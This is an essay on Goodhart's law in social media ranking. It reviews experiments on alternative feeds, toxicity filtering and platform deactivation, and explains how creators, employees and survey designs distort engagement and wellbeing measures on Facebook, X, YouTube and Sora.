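Prompts are a subtler case because they do change people's behaviour. An app can offer a ready-made "Congratulations!" under a friend's news, so that one tap adds a comment. The friend may be pleased, but less so than by a message that someone thought of sending, and the person who tapped has hardly thought about the friend. This resembles the fever drug in Manheim and Garrabrant's account. Friendship normally leads to comments by giving people something to say, but the button supplies the words without the friendship. Comments then become a worse sign of friendship, even for a company that only wants to observe it.

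### Five alternative feeds

Random assignment can settle what a feed does to people, which surveys can't. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports the largest independent experiment so far. The researchers recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension. Each time a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election, and the final sample had 9,386 people.

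A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five algorithms:

- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
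- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points, which is about how much it grows in two and a half years in the United States, on average. The algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Reports of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of *Add News* (−0.068) and *Challenging Stereotypes* (−0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news and posts that contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones from accounts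 people had chosen to follow.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A company that tracked minutes would have judged the same set of algorithms a failure on Facebook and a success on X, although the algorithms did not detectably change how participants felt about their lives.

The algorithms made people slightly less hostile to their opponents, but also slightly less pleased with their feeds and no happier. These results suggest that one good outcome is not a reliable sign of the others.

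### Filtering out toxic posts

Platforms may also try to lower a measure, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed. This seems sensible if rude and hateful posts make readers miserable, as many people assume. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

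Their extension hid posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, Google's toxicity software, which estimates what fraction of readers would call a text toxic. The posts below moved up to fill the gap. Some of the control group saw their ordinary feeds. For the rest, the extension hid the same number of posts at random, in case people dislike having posts disappear. Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression at the start, after six weeks and after twelve weeks.

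Filtering made people feel worse. Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD (standard error 0.05), loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the share of participants with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no effect on mental health, and the filter raised symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with that group. Symptoms were still higher at the twelve-week survey. Treated participants were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being in an experiment.

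Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed signs of other people's lives along with the hostility. A reader can learn from a friend's furious post what the friend cares about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers rather than large accounts. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics, not friends. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the reader's own side. There was also some evidence that people thought worse of themselves when they could no longer see others behaving badly.

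This is the causal kind of Goodhart failure with the sign reversed. Even if people who see many toxic posts are unhappier than others, showing them fewer did not make them happier, and the method used to reduce the number did some harm.

This estimate may be too large, since the winner's curse is worst in small trials. If the true effects of changing a feed have an SD of 0.05, as large as the uncertainty in this estimate, correcting for the curse halves the estimate to about 0.075 SD. That would still be a harm, and larger than the benefit people get from leaving Facebook.

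### Taking the platform away

Deactivation experiments pay people to stop using a platform, which reduces every measure of their engagement on it to zero. The largest is reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between academics and Meta. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

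Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who left Facebook for the full period scored 0.060 SD better on the three questions combined, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. The Instagram result was no longer significant after a correction for the study's many outcomes. Allcott and colleagues (2026) published the same estimates in an economics journal. For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by 0.27 SD on average.

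The benefit may come from older people on Facebook and young women on Instagram, although the researchers had not planned those comparisons in advance. In an earlier four-week experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, some of the same researchers found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations.

People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram mainly with other apps rather than with life offline. A similar experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users had a different result. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time socialising than those who gave them up for a day. Most participants had used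 ChatGPT mainly for work and other tasks, and without it they asked other people for help.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram from their data using the usual non-experimental methods, ignoring the random assignment. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. A company therefore can't fix a correlation between use and wellbeing by discounting it a little, because it doesn't know whether the correlation overstates or understates the effect.

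Meta seems to have had evidence of its own. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results, while a staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect.

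Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The documents behind the filing were not public, and Horwitz gives no sample size or effect size. The one-week test is open to Meta's objection because participants know they have quit Facebook and have probably read that it is bad for them. The result does point the same way as the larger experiment, which Meta's own researchers helped run and which tried to limit this problem by having the control group quit as well.

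Deactivation experiments measure the average effect of everything people do on a platform, so they can't show how one more comment from a friend affects wellbeing. A small overall harm may be the sum of larger benefits and harms, as the toxicity trial suggests. The experiments are still evidence against treating more engagement as a rough guide to more wellbeing, because people who stopped using the platform lost all its likes and comments and felt slightly better.

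### What a null result can show

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on wellbeing, but it may have been too imprecise to detect a small one. Its effect on polarization, 0.027 SD, was significant at the 5% level, so the margin of error was less than about 0.027 either way. If the wellbeing measure was equally precise, an estimate could have reached 0.027 without being significant, and the true effect could have been as large as 0.05. Quitting Facebook for five more weeks had an effect of 0.06, so the experiment can't rule out that a better feed improves wellbeing nearly as much as quitting.

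The experiment also changed only a small share of what participants saw, because people do most of their scrolling on phones, where the extension didn't work. If the extension reached a quarter of what a participant saw, and effects are proportional, an algorithm with a full effect of 0.05 SD would have shown an effect of about 0.013 SD. Pooling the algorithms could have hidden a gain from one and a loss from another. Six months may be long enough for people to get used to a new feed but not for a friendship to grow or fade because of it. The experiment also couldn't detect changes in what creators post.

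It is still informative about large effects. A feed that improved wellbeing as much as a typical psychological intervention would have been obvious, even at a quarter of the dose. The toxicity trial also shows that a study using a desktop extension can detect a large enough effect on mood, though the effect it found was harmful.

Facebook was in a much better position to test its own claim. If the whole correlation between active use and wellbeing were causal, an increase of 0.2 SD in active use would have raised wellbeing by about 0.03 SD. A simple comparison would need about 17,400 survey answers from people with the new ranking, and as many from people with the old one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Some of the benefit would have reached friends in the comparison group who received the extra comments, so the company might have needed more. But the total of 34,800 is about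 half the number of people it surveyed in late 2017 to decide how many points to give a comment.

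## What do creators do once they know the measure?

An experiment on Facebook's users could have shown whether extra comments made people feel better, but not what publishers and political parties would post once comments earned points across the whole site. Suppose a page has 100,000 followers and Facebook tries a new formula on 1% of its users. Only about 1,000 of the page's followers get the new ranking, so the page has almost no reason to write for the new formula until Facebook launches it to everyone. Facebook's tests before the 2018 launch would therefore have left out nearly all of the creators' response.

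Creators want reach, and the platform gives reach to posts that score well, so creators make posts that score well. This is adversarial Goodhart, though creators don't have to mean any harm or even know how the score is calculated. For example, a woman who runs a baking page might one day skip the recipe and ask whether it is shameful to put raisins in scones. She gets ten times her usual comments, and the page's statistics show that far more people saw the post. She posts more like it, and within a few months her page is mostly arguments about scones.

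### Creators who change and creators who survive

A feed can also fill up with worse posts without any creator changing. In an invented example, 100 pages each post once a day, and 20 of the pages post angry content. At first every post gets the same number of views. Then the platform adopts a formula that gives an angry post six times the views of a calm one.

| | Calm pages | Angry pages | Angry share of posts | Angry share of views |
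|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| New formula, nobody changes | 80 | 20 | 20% | 60% |
| New formula, 30 calm pages give up | 50 | 20 | 29% | 71% |
| New formula, 20 calm pages turn angry | 60 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

Creators game the measure only in the last row. In the second row, the formula has selected from posts that already existed. In the third, calm pages have left because few people saw their posts, so the site has become angrier even by a count of posts, though no page has changed its tone.

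To tell these apart, a researcher has to follow the same accounts before and after a change in the ranking. The Polish party did this for its own posts, but its figures are only an estimate. The study of X by Epstein and colleagues instead compared two sets of posts from the same two months, so it measured selection.

### A model of quality and tricks

Suppose that creators do change their posts. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement in two ways. They can make the post better, which is expensive, or they can use tricks such as offensive wording, which are cheap. In one of their examples, a post with quality q and an amount g of tricks has

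engagement = q + g,

benefit to the reader = q − g/t + α,

cost to the creator = q + γg.

t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the post and nothing if it doesn't, and pays the cost either way. The platform leaves out any post with a negative benefit, because the reader would skip it, and shows the remaining post with the most engagement.

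Suppose there are two creators, with t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0, so that tricks are free. Each creator then adds as many tricks as the reader will tolerate, g = q + 1, which leaves the reader with zero benefit. Engagement is 2q + 1, so the creator with the higher quality wins.

Neither creator will spend more than 1 on quality, since winning is worth only 1. Neither can settle on a fixed amount either, because the other could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone, each picks an amount q at random, evenly between 0 and 1. A creator who spends q wins with probability q, so every choice of q breaks even on average.

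The better of two such posts has an average quality of 2/3. The table compares this feed with one that picks posts at random, where creators make no effort, and with one that ranks by quality, where they gain nothing from tricks.

| Feed | Quality of the post shown | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ranked by quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
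| Ranked by engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement gets creators to invest in quality, but their tricks cancel out everything the reader would have gained. Each creator breaks even on average, whereas with a random feed each would earn 0.5 for no effort. But a creator who gave up tricks while the others kept using them would lose.

The platform might never notice, because posts with more engagement are always of higher quality here, even though no post is worth anything to the reader. Immorlica and colleagues looked for a real example in a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their feeds. Tweets whose writers seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The researchers treat anger as the trick and likes as a sign of quality. But this is weak support, because people may have liked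 the tweets for their anger.

If all readers are alike and an effortless post is worth something to them, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than a random feed. If readers differ in their tolerance for clickbait, engagement ranking can leave them better or worse off. When readers fall into many distinct groups, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each creator writes for one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. The model assumes that readers can judge a post before opening it, which favors the platform. Real clickbait works because readers can't do this, so they can end up worse off than if they hadn't opened the post.

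Quality falls when tricks become harder. If γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the average quality of the post shown drops from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put much of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, which makes gaming easier, may improve the quality of what people see. But a reader in this example would want tricks to be harder, because trickery also falls, from 1.67 to 1.06, and the reader's benefit rises from 0 to 0.08.

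### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Platforms can't rank posts by quality because they can't observe it, so they need a measure that creators can raise only, or most easily, by making better posts. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study when a measure has this property. They call people's response to a rule *improvement* if it makes the intended outcome better on average and *gaming* if it doesn't.

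Their running example is a software company that prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants learn this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved the applicants. If good engineers are just more likely to contribute, the company gets more contributions but no more skilled applicants. Before anyone responds to the rule, the company's data on applicants could look the same in both cases.

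The proof that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge works by turning one problem into the other. Suppose someone had a method that always finds a rule that rewards improvement if one exists, and otherwise reports failure. Take two linked variables, such as comments and friendship, where nobody knows which causes which. Use the method to look for a rule that will strengthen friendships when people can change only how much they comment. If comments cause friendship, the method finds a rule. If friendship causes comments, no such rule exists, and the method fails. Either way the result reveals the direction of causation, which correlations alone generally can't. The method must therefore have drawn on causal knowledge, for example from an experiment. (The proof assumes that changing a cause in some way can always raise its effect.)

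This applies to a method that always works, and a company could still find a good formula by luck. The measure doesn't have to be a cause of the goal, either. Miller and colleagues give a case in which people are rewarded for an effect of the goal, and the goal improves anyway because raising the effect together with a cause of the goal is easier for them than raising the effect alone. Points for comments could likewise have improved Facebook if the easiest way to get comments had been to write something worth discussing, but BuzzFeed's staff found an easier way. Whether a formula rewards improvement therefore depends on what creators find easiest as well as on how the measure and the goal are causally related, and a company that knows its readers well may know little about what its creators find easy.

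### Posts that beg for likes

Facebook was already dealing with creators who gamed its measure when its staff worked out the points for meaningful interactions in December 2017. That month, Silverman and Huang (2017) announced in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* that the company would demote posts that goad people into reacting, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" They said these posts exploited the News Feed algorithm to get more reach. Facebook's teams had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to recognise them. Publishers would have a few weeks to adapt before pages that used the tactic repeatedly lost more reach.

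This is good evidence that some creators were writing for the measure, since few of them can have cared how many of their readers were born in April. It also shows why a company can't simply ban requests for engagement. Some requests have a good reason, so Facebook exempted posts that asked for travel tips, raised money or circulated a report of a missing child. The rule also would not have caught BuzzFeed's list about white people, because an article can provoke an argument without asking for comments or shares.

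The demotions covered only English at first. Facebook added six languages by early April 2018, seven more later that month and nine in June. Polish was among the nine, so for more than five months after Zuckerberg's announcement, a Polish page could beg for comments without this penalty. Facebook extended the rule to comments in November and to the audio of videos in January 2019. Silverman and Huang give no figures on whether engagement bait declined.

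### Advice for creators on X

Creators on Facebook had to infer the formula from their results, but those on X can read much of it. On 19 January 2026, X published the code behind its "For You" feed, without the weights. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk had promised an update every four weeks. Twitter had published an earlier version of its code in 2023, and Social Media Today noted that the company never updated it despite a similar pledge. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reported that researchers were also unimpressed with the new release.

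Advice to creators appeared almost at once, and some of it was wrong. PiunikaWeb (2026) told readers that a reply the author answers is worth about 150 likes. The release contained no such number. The ratio matches the 2023 code, in which, according to New York University's CSMaP, a like was worth half a retweet and an answered reply was worth 75. VentureBeat (2026) told companies that a post's success depends on its first half-hour, and that their employees should engage with it in the first ten minutes "to artificially spike the velocity signal". X (2026) mentions no half-hour window in its description of the system. VentureBeat also recommended posts that excite people "enough to reply, but never enough to report".

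This is ordinary marketing advice, and the people who follow it presumably think they are doing their jobs. But following it makes the measure worse even when the advice is mistaken, because creators respond to the measure they believe in, which may not be the one the platform uses. If employees like their company's posts on a schedule, their likes no longer show that they enjoyed the posts, whether or not the half-hour rule exists.

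X published the weights in August. The same day, a creator named Malk told his followers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that people "still optimizing for likes" were invisible, because sharing a link counts 40 times as much as a like. Two weeks later, Houghton (2026) published *X Opens Algorithm*, a guide for musicians that covers video, "reply loops" and penalties for links.

X has since changed its code to counter some of these tactics. Mick found that X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. X has also built, but not turned on, a 70% cut to the scores of strangers' posts with more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Creators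 find out about such changes quickly. With help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, Mick told his followers about the latest release within hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published code to game the system.

### Rage bait and payments

Oxford chose "rage bait" as its word of the year for 2025, after use of the term tripled in a year. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured how common such posts are on Japanese X in *From Detection to Characterization*, using a 1% sample from October 2022 to June 2023. A language model labelled thousands of posts, and the researchers trained smaller models on these labels. The smaller models classified 6.42% of 17.4 million posts as rage bait. These posts were more common in politics, public health and arguments about discrimination. They spread faster than other posts and drew replies with more anger, fear and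 disgust.

The 6.42% is a rough figure. Two people who labelled the same 200 posts agreed on only 78.5% of them. The final classifier also wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless posts in its test set. Many of those posts were chosen because they resembled rage bait, so the error rate on ordinary posts must be much lower, but some of the 6.42% will be false alarms. In a random sample of 20,000 popular posts, the original language model had labelled 4.1% as rage bait. Qi and colleagues did not follow accounts over time, so their data can't show whether anybody took up rage bait because it worked. The data do show that rage bait spreads, which gives creators a reason to try it.

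X has given creators a financial reason to pursue engagement by paying them a share of its revenue. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes a wave of "engagement farming" in Nigeria, where creators need millions of views from verified users to get paid. This is a cobra effect in which the bounty is money. If the prize for winning doubles from 1 to 2 in the model of quality and tricks, the average quality of the post shown rises from 0.67 to 1.33, and the tricks rise by the same amount, from 1.67 to 2.33. Engagement rises by 57%, while the reader's benefit stays at zero.

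X has repeatedly had to change what it pays for. VentureBeat reported that by January 2026 it had stopped counting replies towards payments, to break up "reply rings". In April, Bier said that stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out real creators. According to Social Media Today, he cut payouts to accounts that mainly recirculate other people's posts to 60% and announced a further cut. He said X would not limit anyone's reach but would not pay for "manipulation of the program". TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) objected that X was punishing behaviour its programme had helped to reward. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported that by July X was using its AI model Grok to remove accounts from the programme for soliciting engagement.

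### Mass-produced posts

One of the labels that Mick found in X's code is "llm slop", which X applies automatically for 30 days. The name evidently refers to text that people generate in bulk with large language models. Even if every such post is poor, some can score well because a feed's scores are noisy.

Suppose a post's score is its quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A careful writer produces one post with a quality of 2, and someone with a language model produces 1,000 posts with a quality of 0. The best of those 1,000 will have an error of about 3.2 on average, and it will outscore the careful post about 88% of the time. The mass producer gains this advantage by drawing many more random errors, without finding any weakness in the formula. Agents can therefore exploit ordinary regressional Goodhart, and language models have made this very easy.

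X's ranking system lowers the scores of an author's additional posts, which makes this tactic less effective for a single account. A mass producer can get around that by using many accounts. It is unclear how much reach such posts get on X.

### Employees as agents

A platform's employees also respond to its measures. Miller and colleagues mention evidence suggesting that employers who reward punctuality do not get the higher productivity they might expect. A product team whose bonuses or promotions depend on comments is in much the same position as a creator who wants reach. Suppose it can build either a button that offers ready-made comments or a tool for finding old friends. The button would raise comments by 1% and do nothing for friendship, while the tool would raise comments by 0.3% and make some people happier. The team has a reason to build the button, and its members may sincerely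 believe that comments are good for people.

Employees, unlike creators, also choose which tests to run, how long to run them and sometimes how to count the results. If a team tests 20 useless features and launches any that show a significant gain at the usual 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of launching at least one. If Kessler's correction of Amazon's results is right, bonuses based on the original figures would have paid one product group largely for luck.

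A measure can influence what employees do even if it doesn't affect their pay. Facebook's leaders would not launch Stepanov's change to the ranking of reshared posts if it materially lowered MSI, so a team that wanted to launch a change had to protect the score. A team that gets credit for a rise in comments also has little reason to find out how many came from engagement bait.

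## Does asking people directly avoid the problem?

A creator who wants comments can start an argument, and a ranking based on comments will reward it even if everyone involved later regrets taking part. Many reformers would therefore rank by stated preference, which is what people say they value, rather than by behaviour. Facebook's panel survey was a step in this direction, although the score staff used every day counted comments and reactions. Asking people corrects some of the errors in engagement measures, but a survey answer is also a measure, and each of the four variants of Goodhart's law can affect it.

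### What Twitter's users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preference on the same tweets. The data come from 11 to 27 February 2023, though the study appeared in a journal in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and covered the page so that they did not see the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it.

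The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in SD.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a weak guide to what they wanted, and for politics it was misleading. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets, so a company that judged the algorithm by time spent would have considered it a success.

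Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's.

But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A conservative can honestly answer that they want to see insults from conservatives but not from liberals, and get a calmer feed that is no less hostile to liberals. Milli and colleagues partly fixed this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, a value that did not come from the readers' answers. The feed then had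 much less hostility, and readers did not see more from their own side.

The pool of twenty tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see. Participants also rated their feelings and their preferences in one sitting, so a moment's irritation could have affected both answers. The results were broadly similar, though, when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets.

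The result is from Twitter in early 2023, when its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. X has since replaced that system with one that predicts about sixty responses, so the effects may be quite different in size now. But the study of X feeds from autumn 2024 found a similar mismatch between what the algorithm promoted and what users said they valued.

### Choosing for somebody else

The answers also depend on the question. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024. They said they wanted high-quality news, but they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. The researchers then asked each participant to act as the designer of a recommendation system and put together a news feed for an invented person.

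The resulting feeds prioritised accuracy and diversity, but balanced these against what would interest each person and took their social relationships into account. They drew on better sources than a feed that maximised engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

In the Twitter audit, by contrast, people said what they wanted to see, and choosing posts by their answers removed much of the other political side's content. The two groups were different, so the contrast proves little, but it suggests that "What do you want to see?" and "What should this person see?" measure different things. A company has to decide which one is its goal.

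The study is small, and it can't show how common the gap between wishes and behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who showed no gap. The participants also judged feeds they had just made. They may have chosen well for an invented reader but still not want to read the same feed themselves on the bus.

### From answers to a ranking

YouTube began its satisfaction surveys in 2015. It trains a model on the answers to predict star ratings for viewers it didn't survey. Its ranking system can use a predicted rating for any viewer and any video, together with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes. Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it keeps out of the training data.

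That check shows how well the model predicts ratings, but not whether the ratings are a good guide to whether people are better off. Regressional Goodhart is still a problem, because single answers are noisy and predicted answers add further error.

Valued watchtime, the time people spend on videos they rate highly, also keeps some of plain watch time's bias toward longer videos. YouTube does not publish its formula, but suppose a ranking multiplied a video's length by the chance of a high rating. A 20-minute video with a 55% chance would score 11 valued minutes and rank above a 10-minute video with a 95% chance, which would score 9.5.

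Adding up ratings of single videos does not give a rating of the whole evening either. Someone who watches until two in the morning may honestly give every video four stars and still wish they had gone to bed at eleven. Goodrow's own example of poor watch time, a night spent on random videos, is of this kind. At ordinary levels of viewing, the sum of ratings may track how good the time was. At higher levels, the sum keeps rising while the benefit falls, which is extremal Goodhart again.

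A company can also raise its survey results by changing when it asks, which is metric manipulation, the crudest kind of causal Goodhart. In an invented example, 100 people start a video and 40 finish it. Of those who finish, 32 would give it four or five stars, as would 12 of the 60 who leave. The platform would get 80% favourable answers if it asked only at the end, but 44% if it asked a random sample of everyone who started. A team that moved the question to the end would nearly double its score without improving any video, and it might do so for an innocent reason, such as to avoid interrupting people.

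### Preferences that follow the feed

A subtler causal problem arises if what people see changes what they ask for. The simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which the best-scoring recommender did badly, works this way. A single number describes each video. It could stand for how shocking the video is, with 0 for calm and 1 for very shocking. A user starts out with a taste θ of 0.2, but the taste shifts towards whatever they have watched:

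current taste = (α·θ + sum of the numbers of all videos watched) / (α + how many videos watched).

The constant α sets how firmly the original taste holds. That taste carries as much weight as 50 videos when α = 50, but only as much as five when α = 5. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical user who sees only videos at 0.8.

| Videos watched | Taste if α = 50 | Taste if α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
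| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

In the simulation, the platform asks after every video whether the user would have liked a higher or a lower number, and moves the next video in that direction. The steps get smaller over time. The designers choose only ω, which sets how large the steps are. They test values of ω on a simulated user with α = 50, but real users have α = 5.

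The setting that scored best in the test, ω = 0.19, was predicted to produce a satisfaction score of 61,099 over 100 videos. It produced less than 2% of that, and a setting of 0.31 would have done far better. The platform asked people after every video and got honest answers, but it still chose badly because it was wrong about how fast their answers would change.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A video that exactly matches the user's current taste earns 100,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can account for most of the total.

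The simulation also favors the platform by scoring satisfaction against the user's current taste, so a shift in taste does not count as a loss, though many people would say it should. A user with α = 5 who sees a video at 0.7 on the first day will ask for something much calmer, but after 100 videos at 0.8, the same user will respond to a video at 0.7 by asking for something more shocking. A platform can improve people's answers by finding what suits them or by getting them used to what it has, and the survey results would look the same either way.

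There isn't much evidence on how strongly this happens. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm influences whom people follow, so it gradually changes even the feed of latest tweets. But they cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on affective polarization. Those experiments measured attitudes to political parties, and tastes in videos may be easier to shift.

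### Time that people don't regret

In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, said the company's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". He complained that negative posts increased the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent there. This measure combines engagement with stated preference. If a reader spends t seconds on a post and has a probability p of regretting it, the post's expected unregretted time is t × (1 − p) seconds.

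Suppose someone spends 120 seconds on an argument, with a 60% chance of regretting it, and 60 seconds on a friend's photograph, with a 5% chance. Ranking by time puts the argument first, but ranking by expected unregretted time puts the photograph first, with 57 seconds to the argument's 48.

Measuring unregretted time would be a real improvement on counting seconds, but it treats regretted time as having no value, when that time may do harm. If someone goes from an hour on X with 10 minutes regretted to three hours with 60 minutes regretted, their unregretted time rises from 50 minutes to 120, even though they now regret six times as much. The result also depends on when X asks, because people may enjoy winning an argument in the evening and regret the time only the next morning.

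The model in the code that X released in January 2026 predicts actions, such as liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author or reporting the post. Nothing in the code predicts regret. The weights that readers reported from the later releases are also for actions. X may survey people about regret privately, but its staff would consult the results occasionally, while other numbers rank the feed.

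The "not interested" button is the closest the formula comes to measuring regret, and Milli and colleagues count buttons of this kind as stated preferences. X weights it heavily. At December's weights, a 1% chance that the viewer will press it cancels out a 79% chance of a like. But people press such buttons rarely, and mostly to reject a post they have just noticed. If someone spends an hour arguing with strangers and later regrets it, that hour still counts as interest.

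### Sora's six-month test

In September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Sora, an app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. In the launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged worries about addiction and isolation. It said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and would periodically poll users on their wellbeing and let them adjust what they saw.

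In *Sora 2*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added a test for the app. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service.

Asking about half a year of someone's life avoids some of the trouble with rating single videos. The company would also have made this check only occasionally, and staff would have found it hard to push the result up week by week, so it would probably have come under less pressure than a number that ranks the feed.

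The test still has weaknesses. It asks people to compare their lives with lives they did not lead. Even Allcott and colleagues could not make that comparison reliably without random assignment, and users have far less information than researchers. A majority can also be content while average wellbeing falls. If 60% of users gain 0.1 units of wellbeing and 40% lose 0.5, the app passes, but users lose 0.14 units on average.

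The result would also depend on who counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 people join an app and 600 leave within six months. If 280 of the remaining 400 say their lives are better, the app scores 70%. If only 100 of those who left would say the same, the score for everyone who joined is 38%. The difference would have mattered for Sora, whose downloads had fallen by 45% by January 2026.

The polls probably did not influence the ranking. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (February 2026) gave examples of signals the feed might use, including views, likes, comments, remixes (new versions of someone else's video), follower counts and a user's ChatGPT history, but no wellbeing polls. OpenAI did let people tell the algorithm in ordinary words what they wanted to see, which is a more direct form of stated preference than a poll. Altman's principles extended this to anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll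 and be angry", provided they thought the time was well spent.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app had been open to the public for 175 days, so its first users were six days short of the six months Altman had asked them to look back on. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app shut down on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

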